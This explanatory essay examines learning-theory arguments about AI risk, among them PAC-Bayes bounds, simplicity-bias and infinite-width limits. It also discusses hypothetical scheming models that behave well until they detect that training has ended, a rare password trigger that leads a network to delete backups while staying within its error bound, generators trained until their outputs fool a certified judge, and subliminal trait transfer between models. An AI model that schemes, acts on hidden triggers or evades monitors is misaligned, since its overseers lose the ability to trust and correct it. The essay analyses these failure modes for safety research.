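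In an interview, the neuroscientist Blake Richards argued more carefully that if "general" means good at literally anything, the theorem rules it out. But the set of all tasks includes bizarre ones that nobody wants done, and there is no such proof for the tasks people care about. Richards still expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation, but on empirical grounds, because networks at the time gained more from training on related tasks than from training on everything.

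The best-known exchange took place in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun argued that human intelligence is specialised, pointing to how badly people play chess compared with machines. It was Hassabis who brought up the theorem, to concede that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he maintained that brains and large AI models are general in the sense that, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer), they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

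Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that for every prediction program, there is a computable sequence that defeats it. Running the program and making each next item the opposite of its prediction produces such a sequence. So a program that can carry out any computation still cannot learn every computable pattern from data. But few people need to predict a sequence designed to defeat their own predictor, so the proof has little bearing on useful AI.

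LeCun did later co-author *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which cites the theorem against definitions of general intelligence that require strong performance on every computable task. That use is fair. The paper also cites the theorem in favour of specialisation, arguing that an AI that has to "fold proteins and fold laundry" will probably not match a specialist at folding proteins.

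This second use also assumes that the two tasks have too little in common for one system to learn both well. The theorem does not show this, and Goldblum and colleagues found shared structure across very different data sets. Goldfeder and colleagues offer better support for their claim when they cite evidence that tasks can interfere with each other in training. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialists by developing specialised parts internally, which makes the claim harder to test. Williams reported that Levent Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which is also a general assistant, so breadth has not prevented the model from contributing to frontier mathematics.

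The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is ambitious. It is a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. LeCun, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, also accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no system is best at every possible problem, but they don't rule out a system that exceeds humans at nearly everything people care about, which is the possibility that matters for arguments about risk. The tasks people care about are a tiny, patterned subset of all possible problems, and a system could beat humans at all of them while doing worse on random problems that nobody poses. Averaged over all possible problems, humans do no better than octopuses, yet humans can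 capture octopuses and keep them in aquariums. The theorems have no bearing on whether a more capable AI would seek power over people.

### Learning what people want from what they do

A preference for simplicity helps with prediction, but not with every kind of inference. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a no-free-lunch result about human values. One proposal for aligning an AI is to let it watch people, infer what they want, and act on that. Because people make mistakes, the AI also has to infer how their choices differ from what they want.

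In the formal version, a reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p, which represents all of a person's rationality and biases, turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy π completely and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π for every reward function.

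Suppose an observer knows what Ann would do in every situation, including that she always takes an umbrella when it rains. Ann may want to stay dry and plan well, want to get wet and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and carry the umbrella out of habit. More observation cannot show which is true, because the observer already knows how she would act.

Acting cautiously doesn't guarantee the AI a small loss, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the AI must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. If it flips a coin, its expected score is 0, a loss of 1 compared with pressing the right button. That is half the worst possible loss, which is the 2 it would lose by pressing the wrong one.

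Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Any pair (p, R) determines the policy π, so no pair can be much simpler than π, and some absurd pairs are barely more complex. One example is a planner that ignores rewards, combined with a reward of 0 for everything. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds little complexity, so the theory that Ann wants to get wet and always fails is about as simple as the theory that Ann wants to stay dry.

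These results assume a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but offer this as a conjecture. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The theorem proves that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to identify what someone wants. It does not prove that an AI cannot learn human values, because an AI can use further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For instance, assuming that people usually act in ways that help them get what they want rules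 out an Ann who wants to get wet but always fails.

In practice, it is hard to find assumptions that are both true and strong enough to be useful. A common one is that people choose better actions more often and make random errors. This fits many data sets, but human errors are often systematic. Under this assumption, someone who leaves home late and misses the same train every morning would look like someone who wants to miss it. Asking people what they want does not remove the problem, because answers are behaviour too, and an AI that learns from them has to assume something about when people are sincere and well informed.

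A wrong assumption can make an AI confidently wrong, so developers should state their assumptions and test them on cases where people's wishes are clear. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising approach. It starts by assuming that a person's errors are random, then adjusts the planner to fit the systematic errors in that person's behaviour.

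## Check what a PAC-Bayes generalisation bound covers

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs a preference among the solutions that fit its data. If someone writes that preference down before seeing the data, a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") guarantees an upper limit on how often the trained network will err on new inputs of the same kind. The limit applies only to average error, which rare failures barely affect.

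### The bound and its terms

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. A common form states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error on new inputs ≤ average training error + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

Both averages are over networks drawn from the posterior, a distribution over networks chosen after seeing the data. The number of training examples is n, and δ is an upper limit on the chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior, the distribution fixed before seeing the data. It is the average, over the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of each network's posterior probability to its prior probability. If the prior gives 1,024 networks equal probability and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the KL is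 ln 1,024, or about 6.9.

Suppose the number of training examples, n, is 60,000 and δ is 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is about 9.2, and a KL of 5,000 adds √(5,009/120,000), or about 0.20, to the training error. A KL of 1,000,000 adds about 2.9. Even with a perfect training score, the theorem would guarantee only that the error rate is at most 289%, which is true of every network, so the bound is vacuous. In this example, the bound becomes vacuous once the KL reaches about 120,000.

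Wilson gives a short proof of a simpler version, for a single network h picked from a list. For a network fixed in advance, the chance that its training error understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Now allow each network on the list a failure probability of P(h)·δ, where P(h) is its prior probability, and solve for t:

t = √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for every network on the list at once, including the one training selects.

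The proof requires no assumption about how training works, but the prior must be chosen without using the training data. Otherwise, someone could give the trained network a prior probability of 1, which would make the penalty almost zero however badly the network generalised.

In this version, ln(1/P(h)) replaces the KL term. A popular prior halves a network's probability for each extra bit in its compressed description. Under that prior, a penalty of 5,000 corresponds to a compressed file of about 900 bytes, so the bound is good when the network fits the data and compresses well.

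### What a 20% bound permits

Suppose a bound proves that a network errs on at most 20% of inputs. If some type of input makes up a fraction p of the total, the bound only limits the error rate on that type to 0.2/p. This limit is 100% or more for any type that makes up 20% of inputs or less, so the network could get every input of that type wrong without violating the bound.

Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a certain password. A network gets 3% of ordinary requests wrong and every request with the password wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.01%, far below the limit. The bound holds whether the network responds to the password by misspelling a word or by deleting the company's backups, because each counts as one error.

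Better bounds help only a little, because with 60,000 examples the formula adds 0.9 percentage points to the error bound even when the KL is zero. It therefore cannot rule out any behaviour on a trigger that appears in less than 0.9% of inputs. Tighter versions of the theorem reduce this minimum but do not eliminate it. A trigger that occurs once in a million inputs has a 94% chance of not appearing in the training set.

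The theorem also assumes that the training examples and the new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. A cow detector trained on photographs of cows in fields has no guarantee for cows on sand. The guarantee also doesn't cover scheming, where a model might wait for a sign that training is over. If that sign never appears in training, the later inputs come from a different distribution. If it appears in training but very rarely, the sign is like the password.

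The general bound is about an average over networks, so an average error of 20% could mean that one network in five is wrong about everything and the other four are perfect. Wilson considers it a misconception that PAC-Bayes bounds never cover the single network that a company deploys, and the proof above shows why. A posterior that puts all its probability on one network gives a bound for that network, but the penalty is then ln(1/P(h)), which is often much larger than the KL for a spread-out posterior.

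Finally, the formula reflects how a network works inside only through the probability the prior gave that network. A network that follows instructions because it has learned to be helpful can have the same training error as one that follows them to avoid correction.

### The record of non-vacuous bounds

Older bounds depend on how many different labellings a network could fit, so they are looser for larger networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that for handwritten digits such bounds become vacuous with as few as 72 units in the first layer. They used PAC-Bayes to obtain much tighter bounds for networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters.

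They trained each network with SGD on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Then they replaced each parameter's value with a bell curve, and adjusted the centres and widths of the curves to minimise the bound. A wide curve means the parameter can vary without adding much error, so it takes less information to specify. They centred the prior on the network's random starting values, which did not depend on the data.

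The resulting KLs ranged from 5,144 to 8,558. A tighter version of the formula above gave bounds of 16% to 22%, while the error on test images was about 3%. These figures describe networks whose parameters are redrawn from the bell curves for every input, not the original network. When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels instead, the KL rose to 201,131 and the bound to 135%. A high bound is correct here, because this network got about half of the test images wrong.

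Later work covered single networks and language models. Wilson cites a 2022 bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of parameters that sorts small photographs into ten classes, where guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion parameters. Larger models compressed better and had better bounds. Wilson also cites newer bounds for models with billions of parameters.

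Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended such bounds to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. They studied billion-parameter models on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics problems. They trained a teacher model in the ordinary way, then taught a student to imitate it while changing very few numbers, sometimes only one. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance, and its changes took up almost 15,000 times less space. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the model before training and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

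The application closest to AI safety is to automated judges, models that decide whether another model's output is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified adapted versions of five judges on four benchmarks. Most of the description of a small adaptation consisted of scale factors, one for each layer, that convert stored whole numbers back into parameters. Using one factor for all layers cut one such description from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 labelled examples, the formula above would add about 14 percentage points to the error for the longer description and 6 for the shorter one.

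The descriptions can be this short because the original model counts as part of the prior, so only the changes to it add to the length. The theorem requires the prior to be independent of the data, so it does not apply if the original model has already trained on the examples used for the certificate.

Lamb and colleagues also state that the certificate covers one judge monitoring one fixed generator, with the same parameters, settings, instructions and mix of prompts. Changes that alter the distribution these produce require a new certificate. So a developer who trains the generator further, perhaps until its outputs fool the judge, cannot rely on the old one. Zhu and colleagues likewise exclude environments that change between training and deployment.

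This record refutes a forum commenter's claim, made in a debate about deep learning and AI risk, that all published bounds are "vacuous in practice". The claim has been false since 2017. However, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard applications of PAC-Bayes to the parameters of large models still give vacuous results. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), which uses a PAC-Bayes bound in a theory of learning from human feedback, warns that tight bounds require a prior that assigns enough probability to networks that perform well.

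The commenter also argued that we cannot use statistical learning theory to predict what a powerful model will do in new situations. The non-vacuous bounds do not refute that, because they only cover new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

### Whether the bounds explain deep learning

Wilson goes further and argues that PAC-Bayes and related bounds explain why deep learning works. Many researchers have been puzzled that a network with more parameters than training examples, and enough flexibility to memorise random labels, still does well on new data. Wilson says flexibility does no harm if it comes with a preference for compressible solutions. The bounds fit this account because they are informative for networks trained on real labels and vacuous for networks trained on random ones, and some even tighten as networks grow.

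Wilson also cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fitted the training data. These "guess and check" networks generalised about as well as ones trained with SGD. If so, SGD's biases are not necessary for generalisation, and most of the preference must come from the network's architecture.

The explanation is good but incomplete, because it starts from the finished network. To compute a bound, one trains a network, measures its training error and compressed size, and puts both into the formula, so nobody can compute one for a system that doesn't exist yet. The bound shows that a compressible network that fits its data will generalise, but not why training produces compressible networks. Wilson calls larger models' stronger bias toward compressible solutions an open question.

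### From random networks to trained ones

Many writers on alignment fill this gap by arguing that most settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions, and that SGD behaves almost as if it drew parameters at random and kept those that fit the data. They infer that training finds the simplest function that fits. Some then conclude that scheming is likely, because a schemer's goals can be very simple, while others conclude that it is unlikely, because scheming is complicated.

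*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) provides the best-known evidence for the first link. The network in the paper had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

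Some functions came up repeatedly, and all of the common ones were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a function's simplicity by how well a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. From a curve fitted to the sample, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

Simple functions are therefore enormously over-represented, but the claim that "most parameter settings produce simple functions" is too strong. If the fitted curve holds throughout, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the ten billion most common together account for only about a quarter of random networks. The rest of the probability is spread over a vast number of rarer functions. In practice, training does not produce most of these, because they do not fit the training data.

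The same paper combined this bias with PAC-Bayes. If training drew networks from the prior and kept only those with no training errors, the KL divergence would be ln(1/P), where P is the probability that a random network fits every training label. The bounds were relatively tight, but they depend on the bridge premise that SGD samples the networks with zero training error close to uniformly. The paper labels this premise an informal assumption.

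Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this premise in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even from odd, stopped when it made no training errors, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They repeated this a million times from new random starting points. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same 100 answers, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible.

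For comparison, they needed the results of drawing random parameters and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. Doing this directly would have taken far too long, so they estimated the results with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. The two methods agreed closely:

| | SGD | Random sampling (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
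| Probability held by the 913 functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the network's inductive bias.

The agreement between training and random sampling weakened when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. Average error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the sampled ones. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% under training. The researchers suggest that the two methods agree only when the bias towards a few functions is strong enough to outweigh everything else. Human feedback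 also contains wrong labels, so close agreement on clean digits is weak evidence about a model trained on human ratings.

The experiments were also limited to networks that are small by current standards, test sets of at most 100 items, and questions with two possible answers. The choice of training method had measurable effects. Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order because they are small compared with the difference between good and bad generalisation, but they may not be small compared with the difference between two functions that both generalise well.

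### The Levin-type bound

A theorem seems to explain why random networks favour simple functions. It descends from work by Leonid Levin in the 1970s, and Valle Pérez and colleagues use this version:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function f, and K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

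The theorem relies on the fact that a probable function can have a short code, just as a well-predicted label can. A function with probability 1/1,024 can have a code of about 10 bits. That code, together with a program that describes the network and the coding scheme, fully describes the function. A probable function therefore has a short description if the network is simple to describe.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on each function's probability, so it does not imply that a function with a short description is probable. A function with an upper bound of 1/1,000 may have a probability of 1/1,000 or of 10⁻³⁰.

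Suppose all 2¹²⁸ functions of the seven-input network were equally likely. Nearly all of them need about 128 bits to describe, so the theorem limits the probability of each to around 2⁻¹²⁸, which is the probability it has. The few simple functions have much higher limits, but their probabilities are far below them. The theorem would therefore hold even though the network had no preference for simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does "not prove that maps are biased", only that any bias will follow the bound. Their evidence of a bias comes from the experiments. Mingard and colleagues point out that the bias fades in deep networks with large random weights and certain activation functions, such as tanh, while the bound still holds.

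In a forum discussion of these results, one commenter objected that the theorem would also hold for a network that could represent only a very limited class of functions. For example, a network might only be able to answer "always yes" or "always no", each with probability 1/2. Both functions are simple and the bound is satisfied, but the network can learn almost nothing. Explaining why real networks can learn so many different patterns would require a lower bound as well as an upper one, that is, a proof that every reasonably simple function has at least a certain probability. Related results show that most of the probability lies close to the upper bound, but they don't supply such a lower bound, and they also hold for the network with no preference.

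Joar Skalse, a co-author of the Mingard paper, had used the theorem in that discussion to support the view that simple functions occupy larger volumes of parameter space. Skalse presented this as an intuitive argument and said that no rigorous proof explained the bias. The theorem assumes a finite set of parameter settings, so Skalse called it "essentially just an intuition pump" for neural networks. Someone replied that the set is finite because computers store parameters with finite precision. That satisfies the theorem's assumption, but the theorem still gives only an upper bound.

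Skalse also gave a counterexample to the stronger claim. A very short program can copy a binary number from input to output, but a standard network trained only on odd numbers, whose last digit is always 1, will not reliably copy even numbers. A function that is simple to program can be hard for a network to represent, so anyone arguing from simplicity has to specify which measure of simplicity they are using.

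### From simple functions to scheming

The chain's third claim, that training finds the simplest function that fits, does not follow even if SGD samples perfectly. A sampler draws functions in proportion to their probability, and in the digit experiment dozens of functions together had most of the probability. The experiment also treats networks that give the same answers on the test images as one function. A schemer and an honest model that behave identically on ordinary inputs would count as the same function, so experiments of this kind cannot show which of them training is more likely to produce.

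In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the simplicity argument. Almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to scheme, so training could pick the simplest one. A model that is not a schemer needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions honestly, which may be more complex. Carlsmith cites Mingard's work and the Levin bound as possible evidence that SGD favours simplicity, but says he has not investigated them in depth. He suspects the bound is nearly trivial, since it seems to apply to any distribution over parameters, and finds the experiments more substantive.

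Carlsmith also doubts the advantage is large. A capable model has to understand honesty and reward anyway, so a goal only needs to point to a concept the model already has. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer to an average one takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on the earlier steps in the argument. If SGD favours simple goals only because they free parameters for other uses, saving 50 out of a trillion hardly matters. But if SGD were a perfect sampler, and a model's probability halved with every extra bit, 50 bits would make the simpler model about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and the experiments do not establish it, because they measured answers to yes-or-no questions, not goals.

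An optimist can use the same assumption to reach the opposite conclusion. As Carlsmith notes, a schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to defect, which may take extra parameters. If that reasoning takes 60 bits and the schemer's simpler goal needs 50 fewer, the honest model is about 1,000 times as likely. Nobody has measured either number in a real network, so the argument does not yet favour either side.

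## Check whether an infinite-width limit describes a real network

Mingard and colleagues could estimate the results of random sampling only by treating their network as infinitely wide. Theorists often do this because infinitely wide layers are easier to analyse than finite ones. But a network can be widened in more than one way, and training changes what the network computes internally in some of the resulting limits but not in others. An argument that uses one of these limits needs the bridge premise that real networks behave like that particular limit.

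### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network with parameters θ gives the output f(x; θ) for the input x. Close to the starting parameters θ₀, the output is nearly a linear function of the parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output at x changes with each parameter. If training takes one small step to correct an error on the example x′, it moves the parameters along ∇f(x′). The output at any other input x then changes in proportion to an inner product of gradients:

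K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much correcting the output at one input changes the output at another. The kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters at x and x′. For the straight line f(x) = ax + b, the gradient is (x, 1), so K(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. If the output at x′ = 2 is too low by 1 and the step size is 0.1, one gradient step raises the output by 0.5 at 2 and by 0.1 at 0, and lowers it by 0.1 at −1.

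The line's kernel never changes, because its gradients do not depend on a and b. A network's gradients do depend on its parameters, so its kernel usually changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that under a certain scaling, this change vanishes as the layers get wider. With a single layer of N units, the scaling looks like this:

f(x) = (1/√N)·[v₁φ(u₁x) + … + v_Nφ(u_Nx)]

Here φ is a fixed smooth curve, and the weights u and v start as random numbers of size about 1. The N terms have random signs and add up to about √N, so the factor 1/√N keeps the starting output at about 1. The same factor makes the output change only about 1/√N as fast as any one weight. If every weight moves by about 1/√N in the helpful direction, each contributes about 1/N, and together they change the output by about 1. A network with 10,000 units can change its output by about 1 while each weight moves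 by only about 0.01. The kernel is an average over all the units, so it hardly changes either, and in the infinite-width limit it stays fixed.

The theorem also assumes fully connected layers, a smooth φ, and training in infinitely small steps for a time that does not grow with the width. Under these conditions, training on squared error follows a linear equation that has an exact solution.

A feature is a quantity that a network's hidden units compute, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel. In the NTK limit, each hidden unit keeps the function it had at random initialization, and only the combined output changes. The network therefore fits its data without learning new features.

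### A different scaling gives a different limit

*Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) explains the alternative using a number α that multiplies the network's final output. With a suitable learning rate, each training step changes the input to a hidden unit by about 1/(α√N), where N is the network's width. Setting α to 1 gives the NTK scaling, in which the change shrinks as the network widens. Setting α to 1/√N keeps the change at about 1 for every width, because with a smaller multiplier the inputs to the hidden units must change more to have the same effect on the output.

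Yang and Hu (2020) proposed this second choice, the maximal update parametrisation (µP), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They studied a large family of scalings in which training neither blows up nor stalls. Each has an infinite-width limit in which either the features change or a fixed kernel describes the training, but not both. The default scaling in common software also gives a fixed kernel in the limit, because its learning rate has to shrink with width to keep training stable.

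Any finite network can be widened under either the NTK scaling or µP. Atanasov and colleagues widened an image classifier of width 64 both ways, and found that test loss rose with width under the NTK scaling but fell under µP. Calling a model "close to infinite width" therefore means little without specifying the scaling. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* asserts that wider networks never generalise worse, and correctly restricts the claim to µP in a footnote.

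Yang and Hu also computed both limits for Word2Vec, an early method that learns to represent each word as a list of numbers. The names of American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit, but their positions were essentially random in the NTK limit. The feature-learning limit also did better than the NTK limit on word analogies and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. Ordinary networks came closer to the feature-learning limit's performance as they got wider.

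### Testing a limit with µTransfer

The µP limit predicts that as µP networks widen and settle into a common behaviour, their best training settings, such as the learning rate, will settle too. Engineers could then find these settings on a small model and copy them to a large one, where trying many values is too expensive. The default scaling does not allow this. When researchers used it to widen a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten.

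*Tensor Programs V* (2022) named the copying procedure µTransfer and tested it on language models. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's training. In another test, settings from a 13-million-parameter model worked for one with 350 million.

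The researchers tested whether the infinite-width limit describes real networks by training large networks and comparing them with the prediction. The test supports copying only certain settings. Settings for regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its data, did not transfer. The theory covers changes in width, while the evidence for copying settings across depth, batch size and training time comes from experiments. The researchers also warn that the method may not be enough when a model trains further on a small data set.

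Atanasov and colleagues report that in image and language models under µP, the loss, the predictions on individual test items and the internal representations all became similar across widths at sizes people use in practice. A safety researcher could reasonably expect a wider copy of such a model to resemble a narrower one if the data and the rest of the training stay the same. But a company's next model usually differs from its last in more than width, and two models that behave alike may both be unsafe.

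### The dispute over features

One writer on the Alignment Forum argued that kernels are a poor model of deep learning because they cannot learn features. The writer also challenged the view that SGD behaves like random sampling, which means drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the data. In the infinite-width limit, random sampling is equivalent to using a Gaussian process, a kernel method that learns no features. Real networks learn features on one task and reuse them to master another with little data. The writer inferred that SGD and random sampling work differently, and expected their results to diverge on harder tasks even though they agree on simple ones.

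Someone objected that the theorem limits the change in each unit, but combinations of many units might still change. Jacot and colleagues similarly note that the changes in individual units shrink but their collective effect remains significant. The writer accepted that some combinations change, and then claimed only that kernels can transfer very little. Suppose two tasks both involve pictures of eyes. What a kernel method learned on the first task helps with the second only if eyes indicate the same answer in both, and it does harm if they indicate the opposite one.

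Chris Mingard defended the sampling picture by arguing that learning features lets a network be smaller but does not make it generalise better. On this view, a thin network has to shape its early layers to represent the target function at all, while a very wide one has so many random features that its last layer can simply combine the useful ones. Mingard also conjectured that randomly sampled networks of finite width might have useful features too, because the kernel description discards information about the weights. The original writer later found a paper showing that in the infinite-width limit, sampling leaves the distribution of weights unchanged in every layer except the last, but this does not answer the question for finite networks.

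Neither side's theorem is about goals. Anyone forecasting scheming from the sampling picture would have to show that the picture holds for the large networks companies train, and that it predicts behaviour in situations the tests do not cover. The critics needed to show only that real networks learn features, and there is good evidence that they do. Training can therefore build new mechanisms inside a network, possibly including a car detector, a goal or a hidden search for plans, but the evidence does not show which of these it builds. The problem would remain even if networks were pure kernel methods, since a kernel method can also fit a function that behaves well on the training data and badly elsewhere.

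### Whether missing features explain the gap

Kernels often perform worse than the networks they are supposed to describe, and the usual explanation is that they can't learn features. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, tested this explanation on a six-layer transformer trained on web text. Sernau replaced the MLP, a small network within each layer, with several alternatives. One was an MLP whose first set of weights stayed frozen at their random starting values, so it couldn't learn features either. The standard neural tangent kernel (NTK) version did worse than even this frozen MLP, so a lack of feature learning can't fully explain its poor performance.

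Sernau's candidate explanation is the training method. The standard NTK models plain SGD, while most modern networks are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. A kernel built to model a variant of Adam performed about as well as the frozen MLP, but the experiment did not show that it matches an ordinary MLP, which can learn features. Sernau expects the two to converge at infinite width but leaves the test to future work.

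This expectation rests on a theorem that an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature it could have learned, so the last layer can select the useful ones by giving them more weight. Like universal approximation, the theorem shows that a solution exists, but not how many units a finite network would need, or that a network selecting among random features would generalise as well from limited data. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends Yang and Hu's dichotomy to Adam and similar methods, and finds that pretraining still does not help in the kernel limit. A better training method can therefore close part of the gap on a single task, but the kernel has no learned features to reuse on the next one.

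### Low-frequency functions and shallow ensembles

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope briefly give two reasons why the inductive biases of networks make scheming less likely. The first is that networks are biased toward low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically on subtle evidence that it is no longer being tested. The second is that deep networks are ensembles of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require.

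NTK theory offers some support for the low-frequency claim. Jacot and colleagues show that when a network trains on squared error in the infinite-width limit, its error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), where t is the training time and λ is the kernel's weight on that component. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the components are waves, and standard kernels generally give low-frequency waves a larger λ than high-frequency ones. Suppose λ is 1 for a low-frequency wave and 0.01 for a high-frequency one. At t = 5, training has removed more than 99% of the low-frequency error but only about 5% of the high-frequency error. At t = 500, it has removed more than 99% of both. The bias therefore delays the learning of high-frequency patterns but does not prevent it. It does favour similar behaviour on inputs close to the training examples when the data leave that behaviour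 open.

Which inputs count as close depends on the network's features. If the kernel is fixed, the random starting weights determine this permanently, but a network that learns features can change it. "Approve the payment" and "Do not approve the payment" differ by two words, yet a useful assistant has to treat them as opposites. A model that has learned to recognise tests might have a feature that is near 1 in a test and near 0 outside one. Its behaviour could then vary smoothly with that feature but change abruptly with the text. The argument against scheming depends on the premise that no such feature forms, which a theorem about fixed kernels cannot establish.

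The ensemble claim fits an experiment on residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its input. Two such layers, f and g, turn x into x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). If g were linear, this would equal x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x)), a sum of separate paths through zero, one or two layers. In a 100-layer network that split this way, the average path would pass through 50 layers. In 2016 Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie deleted single layers from residual networks trained to classify images and found that accuracy usually fell only slightly, as one would expect of an ensemble.

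Most transformers are residual networks too, but their layers are not linear, so the split is only approximate. A network that can work without one of its layers can also still use many layers in sequence for some tasks. As He and colleagues found, transformers with more layers can follow longer chains of steps, and writing out the steps lets them follow even longer ones. The ensemble argument would need an estimate of how many consecutive steps scheming takes, which Belrose and Pope do not give.

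### The subliminal-learning theorem

Linearising a network around its starting point also yields a theorem about how one model can pass traits to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a phenomenon they called subliminal learning, which is described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out any reference to owls. If a teacher can pass on harmful traits in the same way, checking the content of the training data will not catch them.

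Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the theorem. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of gradients of the outputs that the student will copy. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one small step towards them moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with the teacher's own move is

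Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the student trains on. If the teacher took one small gradient step on some task, the student's step also improves performance on that task or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged.

The guarantee can hold even when nothing transfers from teacher to student. Suppose each model has only two parameters and the teacher moves by (3, 4). If the copied output is just the first parameter, the student moves along (3, 0), which is partly in the teacher's direction. If the copied output is four times the first parameter minus three times the second, the teacher's move doesn't change that output, so the student learns nothing.

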